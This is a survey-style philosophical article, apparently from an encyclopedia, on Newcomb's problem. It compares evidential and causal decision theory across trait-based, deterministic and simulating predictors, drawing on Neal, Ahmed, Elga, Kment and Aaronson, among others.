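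In the early 1980s, the philosopher Ellery Eells developed the *tickle defence*, an argument that EDT does not have this consequence. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, Susan can notice the craving before she decides. Suppose half of all people have the lesion, and 80% of those with it feel the craving, compared with 20% of those without it. Once Susan feels the craving, her probability of having the lesion is 0.8. If the lesion influences smoking only through the craving, that probability stays at 0.8 whether or not she smokes. The craving *screens off* the lesion from the act, meaning that once she knows about the craving, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. EDT therefore allows her to smoke for pleasure.

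Ahmed suggested that the same defence might reconcile the theories when a trait-based predictor fills the box, at least for Shafir and Tversky's subjects. If they believed that the program detected whatever caused their initial inclinations, then once they noticed those inclinations, their final choice would give them no further evidence about the prediction, and EDT would recommend both boxes. But participants in a Newcomb problem all want money and believe the same things about the set-up. Neal therefore argues that the trait must affect their choice through something other than these desires and beliefs, such as which argument they find convincing.

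He constructs a matching version of the lesion case, in which everyone wants to smoke and knows that the correlation with cancer isn't causal. The lesion inclines people towards a decision rule that permits smoking, such as CDT. Susan has no craving that would reveal whether she has the lesion, so her decision itself is evidence about it. In this version, EDT does seem to recommend abstaining.

Ahmed and Eells both considered this kind of case and rejected it, for different reasons. Ahmed argues that a realistic lesion would also promote smoking among people who have never heard of the correlation. CDT and EDT don't disagree for those people, so the lesion can't be working through the choice between the two theories. Neal replies that we can stipulate a population in which everyone has heard of the correlation. Eells argues that rational agents will settle on the correct rule whether or not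 they have a lesion. That holds only if nobody makes a mistake about decision theory, but people have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for fifty years, so some of them are probably mistaken. If all the participants were perfectly rational, the problem would also be uninteresting, because they would all choose alike and the predictor would need no skill.

Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* takes up the attempt to bring EDT closer to causal intuitions, using Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) says this approach overcomes some of the objections to Eells, but argues that the reconciliation needs more questionable assumptions in Death in Damascus, a problem in which the agent will wish she had chosen differently whatever she chooses.

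To change EDT's advice about the boxes, the tickle also has to screen off nearly all of the trait's influence, because the prize is a thousand times what the participant gives up by one-boxing. Suppose that, after examining her inclinations, she still thinks the opaque box has a 0.50 probability of being full if she one-boxes and 0.49 if she two-boxes. EDT values the options at $500,000 and $491,000, so it still advises her to take one box.

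### Whether anyone could face a real Newcomb problem

J. L. Mackie wrote in 1977 that no conceivable situation satisfies everything we naturally read into Newcomb's problem. Ahmed called the problem science-fictional, even with a predictor that is only 90% accurate. José Luis Bermúdez examined proposed real-life examples and rejected them all. He asked anyone who believed such cases exist to describe one fully and explain how a rational person could come to have the required conditional probabilities.

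Many real choices have been proposed as Newcomb problems. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, mentions voters, for whom going to the polls is evidence that like-minded people are going too, and Calvinists, for whom resisting temptation is evidence that God chose them for heaven long ago. Spencer, in *Newcomb's Problem*, adds monetary policy and prisoner's dilemmas. Bermúdez accepts that people face such choices, but he counts a choice as a Newcomb problem only if EDT and CDT disagree about it. He thinks a real chooser can gather all the readily available evidence about the prediction before she acts, so that her act adds no further evidence. Gallow notes that this argument is closely related to the tickle defence, though Eells used that to defend EDT, not to deny that Newcomb problems exist.

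*Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987) excludes genetic cases on another ground. It claims that a gene that influences the choice is like a predictor who ensures her forecast is right by interfering with the agent's decision, and that the two theories, properly qualified, don't diverge in these cases. This is plausible for a gene that removes the agent's control over the decision, but much less so for Neal's minority group, where 45% of the members do the opposite of what the predictor forecasts.

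Neal offers his scenario as an answer to Bermúdez's challenge, and it seems a good one. It specifies where the predictor's data come from, and the participant's ignorance of her category explains why her choice is evidence. Nobody is likely to spend the money, but the scenario needs no new technology. Mackie could still object that he had a highly accurate predictor in mind. Nozick guessed that everyone would take both boxes if the accuracy were only 0.6. Neal has shown that the conflict between the theories could occur in ordinary life, but he agrees that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts.

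### The impersonal problem and the case for two boxes

Neal first simplifies the predictor further to argue for two-boxing. In his *impersonal* Newcomb problem, the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. It estimates the proportion q of people who would one-box and puts the million in every opaque box if q is above one half, and in none otherwise. Participants learn that q is either R or 1 − R, but not which.

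Suppose the population is the adults of Toronto and R is 0.8. A participant who regards herself as a typical Torontonian starts out thinking that q is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. If she one-boxes, Bayes' rule gives the probability that most people do the same:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same calculation, if she two-boxes, the box is empty with probability 0.8. EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. But every Torontonian finds the same thing in the opaque box, so the city's two-boxers always get exactly $1,000 more than its one-boxers. The taunt that two-boxers would be rich if they were so clever therefore fails here. Neal concludes that two-boxing is right for the same reason that Susan should smoke, which is that the act and the bad outcome are correlated only through common causes that the act can't affect.

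Neal then extends the conclusion to predictors that make a separate forecast for each person. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, whose descendants differ in religion, diet, reading and perhaps in how they reason about the boxes. The predictor is right 80% of the time, but the participant doesn't know how it makes its forecasts. It might use library records or bowling scores. Neal argues that if she knew which causes linked her choice to the forecast, she would see that she should take both boxes. He reasons that since this is true whatever the causes are, she should also take both boxes when she doesn't know them. He suspects that people take only one box because there are too many possible causes to picture, which encourages what Shafir and Tversky called quasi-magical thinking.

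A one-boxer can point out a gap in the bridge. In the impersonal problem two-boxers are always richer than their one-boxing neighbours, but with individual forecasts they are usually much poorer. Neal's example with two groups shows where that difference comes from:

| | One-boxers' average | Two-boxers' average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority group | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Minority group | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
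| Everyone | $770,000 | $231,000 |

Two-boxers do better within each group. One-boxers do better overall only because most of them belong to the group whose boxes the predictor always fills. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and in medicine it would be a good reason to distrust the overall averages. If a drug helps both men and women but most of the people who take it belong to the sicker sex, the raw comparison makes the drug look harmful. The table strongly supports two-boxing against this predictor, at least for anyone who wants to know what difference her choice makes.

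A defender of EDT can accept the table and still reject taking both boxes. John Pollock imagined that the forecast depends on a gene and that the participant can take a test for it. He argued that she should take both boxes after the test, whatever the result, so she should also take both without it. Ahmed objects that these are different problems, because her choice is evidence of what is in the box only before the test. Insisting that this change makes no practical difference assumes that EDT is wrong.

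Ahmed's reply is consistent, but it has an awkward consequence. Neal thinks EDT would recommend paying to learn whether one has the rule-changing lesion and then smoking regardless. Whether it would depends on what paying for the test is evidence of. Suppose that half the population has each gene, that the forecast is right 80% of the time, and that asking for a test reveals nothing about one's genes. Taking a free test and then both boxes is worth $501,000, while refusing the test and taking one box is worth $800,000, so EDT recommends turning down free information about the contents of the box. A committed evidentialist may accept this, but most other people will think it resembles the behavior of Lewis's ostrich.

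### Changing the act and changing the decision theory

So far the participant's traits have been fixed before she thinks about the boxes. A questionnaire is less clear-cut, because her answers might depend on how she reasons. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, separates these possibilities with a structural equation model, a set of equations in which each variable depends on its direct causes and on some random variation. The variables are:

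- G: the traits the predictor uses, other than the agent's decision theory
- D: the decision theory the agent follows
- M: her beliefs about the situation
- Y: the forecast, 1 for two-boxing and 0 for one-boxing
- A: her act, 1 for two-boxing and 0 for one-boxing

G influences all of the others. D influences the agent's beliefs, her act and possibly the forecast, and her beliefs influence her act. With x for the small prize and z for the large one, her winnings are

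U = xA + z(1 − Y)

No arrow runs from A to Y, so intervening on A doesn't change the forecast, and two-boxing gains x. Intervening on D changes the theory she follows, which may also change the forecast if the predictor picks up signs of that theory, such as eye movements or neural activity.

Sjölander asks which theory a policy-maker should promote if she could get everyone to follow it. He assumes that people's beliefs about the relevant averages are correct. CDT then leads them to two-box. EDT leads them to one-box if the forecast is well enough correlated with the act:

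P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0) > x/z

Now let c be the chance of a two-boxing forecast when people follow CDT, and e the chance when they follow EDT. The average winnings are:

CDT: x + z(1 − c)

EDT: z(1 − e)

Subtracting the EDT line from the CDT line gives x − z(c − e). Sjölander writes Δ for c − e, the effect of the decision theory on the forecast. CDT therefore does better exactly when Δ < x/z, which is 0.001 for the standard prizes.

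The same threshold applies to the correlation and the effect, but the two can be very different numbers. In Neal's example with two groups, the correlation is 0.770 − 0.230 = 0.540, so EDT recommends taking one box. If the groups depend on genes or birthplace, teaching someone a decision theory can't move her from one to the other, so Δ is zero and CDT yields $1,000 more than EDT. Suppose instead that the predictor uses a questionnaire, and that people who have learned CDT answer it slightly differently, which raises the chance of a two-boxing forecast by two percentage points. EDT then yields $19,000 more on average. The smoking lesion resembles the genetic case. In Sjölander's model of it, a decision theory can affect a person's welfare only through her act, and under that assumption CDT does at least as well as EDT.

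Teaching everyone in Toronto to one-box would fill every box if the lessons came before the impersonal predictor took its sample, but would change nothing in the boxes if they came afterwards. Sjölander's agents act independently, so his model has no arrow from one person's theory to the forecast about another. This allows a policy-maker to have an excellent reason to teach one-boxing even though no individual pupil can affect her own box by learning it. A large Δ also doesn't refute CDT as advice at the moment of choice, because by then the agent's theory has already left whatever traces the predictor used.

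We can classify decision theories by the point in the chain from character to act at which they intervene:

| Point of intervention | Effect on a trait-based forecast | What the supposition favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The act | None | Two boxes |
| The decision rule | Only as much as the rule affects the cues | One box if the effect exceeds 0.001, otherwise two |
| The character trait | The forecast changes with the trait | Having the trait that gets the box filled |

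CDT intervenes on the act, while the theory that MacDermott and colleagues describe intervenes on the decision rule. *Decision theory*, a forum post, draws a similar contrast between setting an agent's action and setting its "innards", the circuitry between what it senses and what it does. Intervening on the trait gives odd advice here, because it is better to be in Neal's minority group than in the majority group, but a member of either group still gains $1,000 by two-boxing. A theory might also count more than one of these points of intervention as relevant to rationality, in which case a rational character can produce an irrational act.

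EDT fits into this scheme only indirectly, because it conditions on the act instead of intervening on it. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* discusses a proposal by Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour to bring it in. They suggest that everyone should use the evidential formula, and that EDT and CDT disagree only about whether a choice counts as an intervention. If the participant thinks that her choice is independent of her genes and upbringing, then it gives her no evidence about the forecast, and the evidential formula recommends taking both boxes. Gallow objects that this explains only when an evidentialist will take both boxes, since a causal theorist takes both even if she is sure that her genes and upbringing determined her choice.

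## A predictor that calculates from the past and the laws of nature

Suppose the predictor knows the exact physical state of the world yesterday and calculates today's choice from it. This is possible in principle if the laws of nature are *deterministic*, meaning that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws, determines everything that happens at other times. A member of Neal's minority group could surprise his predictor by being unusual, but surprising this predictor would require breaking a law of nature.

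That makes it hard to say what holding the past fixed involves. Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* describes this difficulty as a conflict between four plausible claims. Suppose the laws are deterministic and a woman has just taken both boxes.

1. If she had taken one box, no law of nature would have been broken.
2. If she had taken one box, the universe would have begun in the same state.
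3. If she had taken one box, something would have been different.
4. If certain things would have been true, then whatever follows from them would have been true as well.

The initial state of the universe and the laws together entail that she takes both boxes. The first, second and fourth claims therefore imply that if she had taken one box, she would have taken both. The same reasoning applies to every other truth, so nothing would have been different, which contradicts the third claim.

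Giving up the third claim would mean that nothing ever depends on what anyone chooses, so most philosophers reject one of the first two. Lewis rejects the first. He thinks the past would have been the same until shortly before the act, when a small "miracle", an event contrary to the actual laws, would have let her take one box. Cian Dorr rejects the second. He thinks the laws would have held and the past would have differed all the way back, though perhaps only microscopically.

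With most predictors, this disagreement doesn't affect what would have been in the boxes. The answers on yesterday's questionnaire would have been the same even if a few particles had been elsewhere. But a predictor that calculates from the exact past state would have started from different data. Suppose the agent takes both boxes, as predicted. On Lewis's account, if she had taken only one, the forecast would still have been two-boxing, so she should take both. On Dorr's account, the forecast would have changed with her choice, so an agent who decides by these counterfactuals should take one, even though her choice has no effect on the past.

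### Ahmed's bets

Arif Ahmed devised bets in which CDT seems to give terrible advice to people who believe in determinism. In Kment's version of the bet on the past, the agent can raise her arm or keep it down. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, combined with the laws of our world, entails that she keeps it down. She is certain of determinism, so she knows that P is true if she keeps her arm down and false if she raises it.

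| | P is true | P is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise the arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

If she raises her arm she will certainly lose $1, and if she keeps it down she will certainly win $1. But P is about yesterday, so on Lewis's account it would have the same truth value whatever she did. If p is her probability for P, CDT values the acts as follows:

Raise: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

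Keep down: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Raising comes out $9 ahead for every value of p, so CDT recommends the bet that is sure to lose. The calculation gives weight to winning $10, which could happen only if a law of nature were broken.

In the bet on the laws, the agent must assert or deny a deterministic theory L. A true statement is worth 1 to her and a false one 0. If she is 99% confident in L, it seems obvious that she should assert it. But suppose L is true and she is going to assert it. On Lewis's account, if she had denied it, a miracle would have occurred, so L would have been false and her denial true. If she is instead going to deny L, asserting it would have required a miracle, which would have made the assertion false.

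For example, suppose she thinks she is equally likely to assert or deny L, whether or not it is true, and that if L is false, it would be false whatever she said. Then:

Assert: 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495

Deny: 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.505

Williamson and Sandgren (2021) point out in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* that, under this form of CDT, people should deny Newtonian physics however confident they are that it is true.

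Dorr's account gives the right answer to both bets, but Gallow describes another bet that it gets wrong. The agent is certain that the laws are deterministic and that the universe began in state c. The first option pays $10 if the universe began in c and nothing otherwise. The second pays $1 if it began in c and $11 otherwise. She should obviously take the first. But if she is going to take the first, on Dorr's account the universe would have begun differently if she had taken the second, and she would have won $11. If she is going to take the second, she would have won nothing instead of $1 by taking the first. The second option looks $1 better either way, so according to CDT she should accept $1 when she could have $10.

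| What CDT holds fixed | Bet on the past | Bet on the laws | Bet on the initial state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The past, allowing a miracle | Recommends a sure loss | Recommends denying L | Correct |
| The laws, allowing a different past | Correct | Correct | Recommends $1 over $10 |

Dorr has suggested that such decisions are too strange for us to trust our judgements about them. This is somewhat plausible, since nobody is ever certain of the exact initial state of the universe. But Lewis's defenders could say the same about Ahmed's bets, so it is no reason to prefer Dorr's account.

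### Elga's argument

One might hope that some better way of supposing an act would get all of these cases right. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no single way of supposing an act can give two answers that causal theorists want. Let D be a deterministic theory that the agent thinks is more likely true than false. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, entails that she raises her hand now. Elga considers two decisions in which she has the same options and beliefs but cares about different things:

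- **The bet on the laws.** Raising her hand endorses D, keeping it down denies D, and she cares only about being right. She should raise it.
- **The Newcomb problem.** She gets a large prize M if H is true, and a small prize T if she keeps her hand down. She can't influence how things were in 1900, so by the two-boxer's reasoning she should keep it down.

Elga assumes very little about supposition. A way of supposing takes the agent's beliefs and an act, and returns probabilities on which she is certain to perform that act. Conditioning does this, and so do Lewis's formula and the counterfactual versions of CDT. The results must look like this, where each letter is a probability and each row adds up to 1:

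| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supposing she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros are there because, if D is true, she raises her hand exactly when H is true.

To get the bet on the laws right, a must be greater than d + f. That is, the probability that she would be right by endorsing D must exceed the probability that she would be right by denying it. Two-boxing however large M is compared with T requires that a + b be no greater than d, because otherwise a big enough M would make it worth raising her hand to get better odds of H. Putting these together gives

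a ≤ a + b ≤ d ≤ d + f < a

which is impossible. EDT avoids the contradiction by one-boxing, and CDT with Lewis's counterfactuals avoids it by getting the bet on the laws wrong.

Elga also proves that no way of supposing the two acts can leave the probabilities of both H and D unchanged. Leaving H unchanged requires a + b = d, and leaving D unchanged requires a = e. The second row must sum to 1, so 2a + b + f = 1, and a is at most one half. But a must also equal the probability of D, which is more than one half. Causal theorists tell the agent to hold fixed her opinions about everything beyond her influence, but here she can't. Elga, himself a causal theorist, doesn't settle on which assumption to give up.

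### Ignoring outcomes that would break a law

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, keep counterfactuals in CDT but tell the agent to disregard some of them. In their example, Simone can bet on a proposition about the past that she thinks is 99% likely to be true. She wins a car worth $10,000 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. But she knows that if it is true, then the past and the laws determine that she won't bet. CDT values the bet at

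0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90

although she can only lose $10 by taking it. Sandgren and Williamson say that "if I bet, I would win a car" may well be true, but it gives her no reason to bet, because she is certain that winning would violate the actual laws.

Under their *Selective Causal Decision Theory*, the agent first crosses out each combination of an act and a state that she is certain would break a law. For each act, she then rescales the probabilities of the remaining states to add up to 1 and calculates expected value as CDT does. In the bet on the past, the only results left are losing $1 if she raises her arm and winning $1 if she keeps it down, so she keeps it down.

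In Newcomb's original problem, the agent has no outcomes to rule out, so she takes both boxes. But if she is certain that the predictor has correctly calculated her choice from the past and the laws of nature, then finding the opaque box empty after taking only that box, or full after taking both, would break a law. If she rules out those outcomes, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon doubts that causal decision theory can, as its inventors hope, recommend two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem.

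It is also unclear how certain she must be that an outcome would break a law. If she must be completely certain, a tiny doubt can reverse the advice. If high confidence is enough, any particular cutoff looks arbitrary. Sandgren and Williamson leave this open.

Williamson and Sandgren's theory doesn't solve the bet on the laws by itself, but they suggest two further changes, either of which would deal with it. One is to let counterfactuals describe impossible worlds, where the agent acts differently although the past and the laws are the same. The other is to deny that the bet is a genuine decision.

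Kment objects that even the repaired theory goes wrong when there is a lawful way to win. Suppose a coin with a 60% chance of tails was tossed yesterday. If the agent raises her arm, she wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. If she keeps it down, she wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. She knows that P will be false if she raises her arm, so raising it gives her a 40% chance of winning, and keeping it down gives her 60%. By Kment's calculation, Selective CDT still recommends raising it. The theory keeps the outcome of winning with a raised arm because that outcome is lawful if the coin landed heads, but it then also counts the unlawful way of winning.

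### Assuming that the act is possible

Kment proposes evaluating each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts the decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws. If the agent is certain that those facts determine her choice, assuming that an act is compatible with them amounts to assuming that she will do it, so the theory agrees with EDT. If she is certain that they don't determine her choice, it agrees with CDT. If she is unsure, it takes a weighted average of the two. The theory gives the right answers in the bet on the past and the coin case.

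It also makes the advice about Newcomb's problem depend on her view of determinism. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and she thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty. If she is certain that the past leaves even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of choosing differently, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she is certain that it leaves no chance, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Kment accepts this abrupt change because an act becomes impossible only when its chance goes from small to none.

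With these figures, one-boxing wins as soon as determinism's weight w in the average satisfies

979,000w > 1,000(1 − w)

This means w must be greater than about 0.00102. If she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two, a credence of roughly 0.2% that the past and the laws determine her choice is enough. So although Kment's theory is a hybrid, it recommends the same choice as EDT for almost anyone who takes determinism seriously, at least when the prizes are this unequal.

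Kment's theory can also recommend denying a theory L that the agent believes. Suppose she gives a 60% probability to "L is true and I am determined to deny it", 10% to "L is true and I am determined to assert it", and 30% to "L is false and my choice is undetermined". On the assumption that she can assert L, the first possibility is ruled out, and the probability that L is true is 10/40. On the assumption that she can deny L, the second is ruled out, and the probability that L is false is 30/90. Since 30/90 is greater than 10/40, Kment's theory recommends denying L, even though she is 70% confident that L is true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but anyone who shares Elga's judgement about the bet on the laws will consider it a serious objection.

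### Denying that there is a decision

The philosopher James Joyce argued in 2016 that Ahmed's cases don't count against CDT, because an agent whose act is determined "could not have done otherwise" and therefore could not have done better. This seems to imply that nobody ever makes a decision if determinism is true. Joyce avoids that conclusion by saying that whether an agent has a decision to make depends on how she describes the possible states. When she decides whether to take an umbrella, she needs to consider only "rain" and "no rain", and both are compatible with either choice. In Ahmed's bets the payoffs depend on facts that determine her act, so she can't leave those facts out of her description.

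Sandgren and Williamson reply that caring about such a fact shouldn't turn a real choice into an unreal one. They also describe a case with three acts and three hypotheses, where each hypothesis rules out a different act. The first act pays $100 if the hypothesis that rules it out is true, and nothing otherwise. Each of the other acts pays $10 whenever it is possible. Two acts are possible whichever hypothesis is true, so Joyce can't say that the agent has nothing to decide. The agent should clearly avoid the first act. But she will choose it if she counts every outcome, including those the hypotheses rule out, and thinks the hypothesis that rules out the first act is likely enough.

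Kment proposes a test with higher stakes, in which an agent chooses between two bets. A bet on determinism pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. A bet against it loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. Suppose the agent is nearly certain that determinism is true. If she ignores the cases in which her act is determined, as Joyce's reasoning suggests, she will bet against determinism to win $1, and it is hard to believe that this is good advice.

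### Beliefs that change during deliberation

Elga's proof uses the same probabilities in both of his decisions. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, replies that the agent may start both decisions with the same beliefs but have different ones when she acts. When she learns what the prizes are, she may become more confident that she will choose a particular option, and so more confident that this choice was predicted from the laws.

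Fusco illustrates this with an accurate predictor in New Jersey. It left $10 in Hoboken if it expected the agent to stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if it expected her to go there. If she begins 75% confident that she will stay, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. As she becomes more confident that she will stay, the value of staying rises towards $10. In a second problem, the predictor put $20 in her bank account if it expected her to stay, and she can collect another $5 only by going to Secaucus. Going is $5 better whatever she believes the predictor expected. So she can start with the same beliefs in both problems but end up sure of staying in the first and sure of going in the second.

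Fusco says the same can happen in Elga's two decisions. If so, the letters in Elga's table stand for different numbers in each decision. If the agent faces both decisions at once, their payoffs add up, and keeping her hand down then dominates only if the small Newcomb prize is worth more than winning the bet on the laws. Otherwise, a two-boxer can consistently choose either option.

The version of CDT that Fusco favours recommends an act that still looks best once the agent is sure she will do it. This can leave her without definite advice. In the first New Jersey problem, it permits her either to go to Secaucus for $15 or to stay in Hoboken for $10.

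Fusco's reply also leaves two problems unsolved. Elga's second proof needs only one set of probabilities, so it applies at each moment of deliberation, and Fusco doesn't say whether to hold the past or the laws fixed. In Ahmed's bet on the past, raising the arm is $9 better for every value of p, so if P is held fixed, CDT will recommend a sure loss however the agent's beliefs change during deliberation.

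### Keeping both the past and the laws

Gallow instead rejects the fourth of his claims, that whatever follows from what would have been true would also have been true. He evaluates counterfactuals by intervening on the act in a causal model. One correct model has variables for her act and for whether there is a miracle. Another has variables for her act and for the initial state of the universe. Her act influences neither the initial state nor whether there is a miracle, so both would have been the same if she had chosen differently.

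No correct model contains variables for the initial state, the act and whether there is a miracle all at once. Gallow requires a model's variables to be distinct, which means at least that every combination of their values must be possible. The initial state and the absence of miracles together determine the act, so some combinations are impossible. The agent can therefore say "the universe would have begun the same way" and can say "no law would have been broken", but she can't combine the two claims. Each claim separately is enough for CDT to give the right answer in the bet it concerns. CDT recommends the $10 option in the bet on the initial state, and also answers correctly in a parallel bet on whether there is a miracle.

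A drawback of Gallow's theory is that it has no answer when a bet depends on both the absence of miracles and the universe's initial state. Suppose one option pays $10 if there are no miracles *and* the universe began in state c, and nothing otherwise. The other pays $1 if both are true and $11 otherwise. Gallow thinks it is unclear what the agent should do, because she might control the combination without controlling either part. By analogy, someone who leaves a coin untossed couldn't have made it land heads and couldn't have made it land tails, but could have made it land one or the other. That is a good reason to doubt that lacking control over each part means lacking control over the combination. But the agent is certain that both parts are true, so she knows that the first option will pay $10 and the second $1, and it is difficult to see why she should hesitate to take the first.

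Ahmed's original bet on the past is also a difficulty for Gallow's theory. If P counts as a fact about the past that her act doesn't influence, the theory holds P fixed, and CDT again recommends raising the arm.

### Treating an act as free of its causes

In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz (2014) traces the difficulty to the fact that things outside a person's causal control can together entail something within it. The past and the laws of nature are both outside her control, but if determinism is true, they jointly entail what she does. She therefore can't consistently hold both fixed while supposing that she does something else.

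We can coherently imagine changing an act while keeping its causes fixed when those causes are things like character or upbringing, because a person disposed to take both boxes could still take one. This is impossible when the causes are the complete past and the exact laws. In most decisions this doesn't matter, because the payoffs depend on much less detailed facts, such as whether it will rain. In Ahmed's bets, the payoffs depend on exactly the facts that determine the act, so an agent who ignores the connection will count on winning money she knows she can't win.

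She can still deliberate, because she doesn't know which act the past determines, and many philosophers think a determined choice can be free. But if she refuses to count on outcomes that would break a law of nature, she should do the same when she is certain that a predictor has calculated her choice correctly, and that rule favours taking one box. A two-boxer who rejects this conclusion must either accept the sure loss in Ahmed's bet or explain why an agent should ignore $10 that she could get only if a law were broken, but not $1,001,000 that she could get only in the same way.

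## A predictor that simulates the chooser

A predictor that works out someone's choice from the physical state of her brain has to follow what the brain does step by step. If the calculation is detailed enough, it simulates a person who stands in front of two boxes and wonders which to take. Suppose the simulated person has the real participant's memories, sees the same room, and cannot tell that she is a simulation. Then anyone who faces the boxes and knows how the predictor works has to allow that she might be the simulation.

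This changes what CDT advises, without any influence running backwards in time. Things happen in this order:

1. The predictor scans the participant and starts the simulation.
2. The simulated person chooses.
3. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the real opaque box if she took one box, and nothing if she took both.
4. The real participant chooses and goes home with whatever is in the boxes she takes.

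The simulated person chooses before the predictor fills the box, and that choice causes the box to be full or empty. The real participant chooses afterwards, and her choice settles only which boxes she takes. Cooper and colleagues point out that an agent in this position can influence either the prediction or her own physical choice, but not both. She doesn't know which one she is influencing.

Neal sets out what the real participant receives in each case:

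| | You are real, and the simulation took one box | You are real, and the simulation took both | You are the simulation, and the real you will take one box | You are the simulation, and the real you will take both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

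If she is real, taking both boxes is $1,000 better whatever the simulation did. If she is the simulation, taking one box is $1,000,000 better whatever the real participant does. Neither choice is better in all four cases, so the dominance argument for two boxes no longer applies.

### The arithmetic

Let s be the agent's credence that she is the simulation. For CDT, the expected gain from taking one box instead of two is

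s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000

She doesn't need to guess what the other version of her does, because it makes no difference to the gain. The formula assumes that she wants the real participant to have the money even if she isn't that participant. If she thinks she is equally likely to be the real participant or the simulation, the gain is $500,000 − $500 = $499,500.

The two choices have equal expected value when 1,000,000 × s = 1,000 × (1 − s), which gives s = 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%. According to CDT, anyone who puts the probability that she is the simulation higher than this should take one box.

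EDT also favors one-boxing. Let R be the probability that the real and simulated choices match. Neal calculates that, if you give equal credence to being the real or the simulated chooser, one-boxing is worth 999,000 × R dollars more than two-boxing under EDT. With a near-perfect simulation, this is almost twice the CDT figure, because CDT counts only the effects of your own choice, while EDT also counts the evidence that the other version has probably taken one box too. At R = 0.5, your choice is no evidence about the other version's, and one-boxing is worth $499,500 more under both theories.

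The theories agree here, so the case can't show which of them is right, but Neal thinks it weakens one argument for EDT. Many people feel sure that they should take one box against a predictor that is almost never wrong, and defenders of EDT count this in its favour. If such a predictor has to simulate people, however, CDT can explain that conviction too.

### Where the argument comes from

Several people had the idea independently. Neal (2006) mentions in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that he had written a paper about it twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed it in a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, as a way to take one box while still believing that the future doesn't affect the past.

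Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He then argues that predicting how many boxes you take is "you-complete", by analogy with complete problems in complexity theory, where a solution to one would also solve every other problem in its class. You could let your choice depend on anything, such as whether the words in some childhood memory have an odd number of letters. A predictor that reliably gets your choice right could therefore predict anything else about you, so by Aaronson's definition it contains another copy of you.

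Neal argues that a predictor could plausibly be very accurate only by measuring your brain and running a simulation of you, and that the simulation would be conscious. He uses this idea to answer a popular argument for taking both boxes, in which Nozick imagines a friend who can see into the opaque box. Whatever the friend sees, he would want you to take both. Neal replies that if you are the simulation, the friend may not exist. If he does exist and understands the situation, he will tell you to take only the opaque box, because he knows no better than you do whether the scene is real.

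Lewis wrote in 1979 that the ideal way to predict whether he would take his thousand was to make a replica of him, put it in a replica of his predicament, and watch what it did. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others could describe such a method without noticing that the person choosing might be the replica.

### Whether accurate prediction needs a simulation

Neal's 2026 paper argues more fully that near-perfect prediction of human beings (99.99% accurate, for instance) requires simulating their thoughts. A predictor that sorts people into categories can improve by using more of their attributes. But once it uses the details of someone's brain, nobody in its records resembles that person closely enough for statistics to help, and it needs to know how brains work. Some people also waver, and their final choice might depend on whether a particular memory surfaces or a pencil breaks in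 the middle of a calculation. To foresee that, the predictor has to simulate the room as well as the person, and the room has to be sealed off from the outside world.

It is unclear whether anyone could ever do this. Classical physics would allow it in principle, but in quantum physics the no-cloning theorem says that nobody can make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state while leaving the original undisturbed. A good simulation is possible only if thought depends on coarser features of the brain, which nobody knows. Neal's guess is that a predictor could in principle create a conscious being quite similar to the participant, but that for some participants this being would have a significant chance of choosing differently. (Copying would be easy if the participants were programs running on digital computers. Neal regards that as a different problem, partly because it is hard to say whether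 two identical runs of a program would be two conscious beings or one.)

People with settled opinions are a problem for his argument. A woman who has told her friends for years that she would take both boxes won't start counting letters. Suppose that one participant in fifty wavers and the predictor knows what the rest have decided. If it guesses at random about the waverers, it will be right 99% of the time without simulating anybody. Aaronson's argument has a similar weakness, because a predictor only needs to know what people will base their choices on, which is much less than everything they could base them on. After one of his readers objected that people can't make their choices depend on just anything, Aaronson narrowed his claim. He said that the predictor has to foresee the choice and whatever the choice might be sensitive to, so it creates another instance of you at least at the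 moment when you choose.

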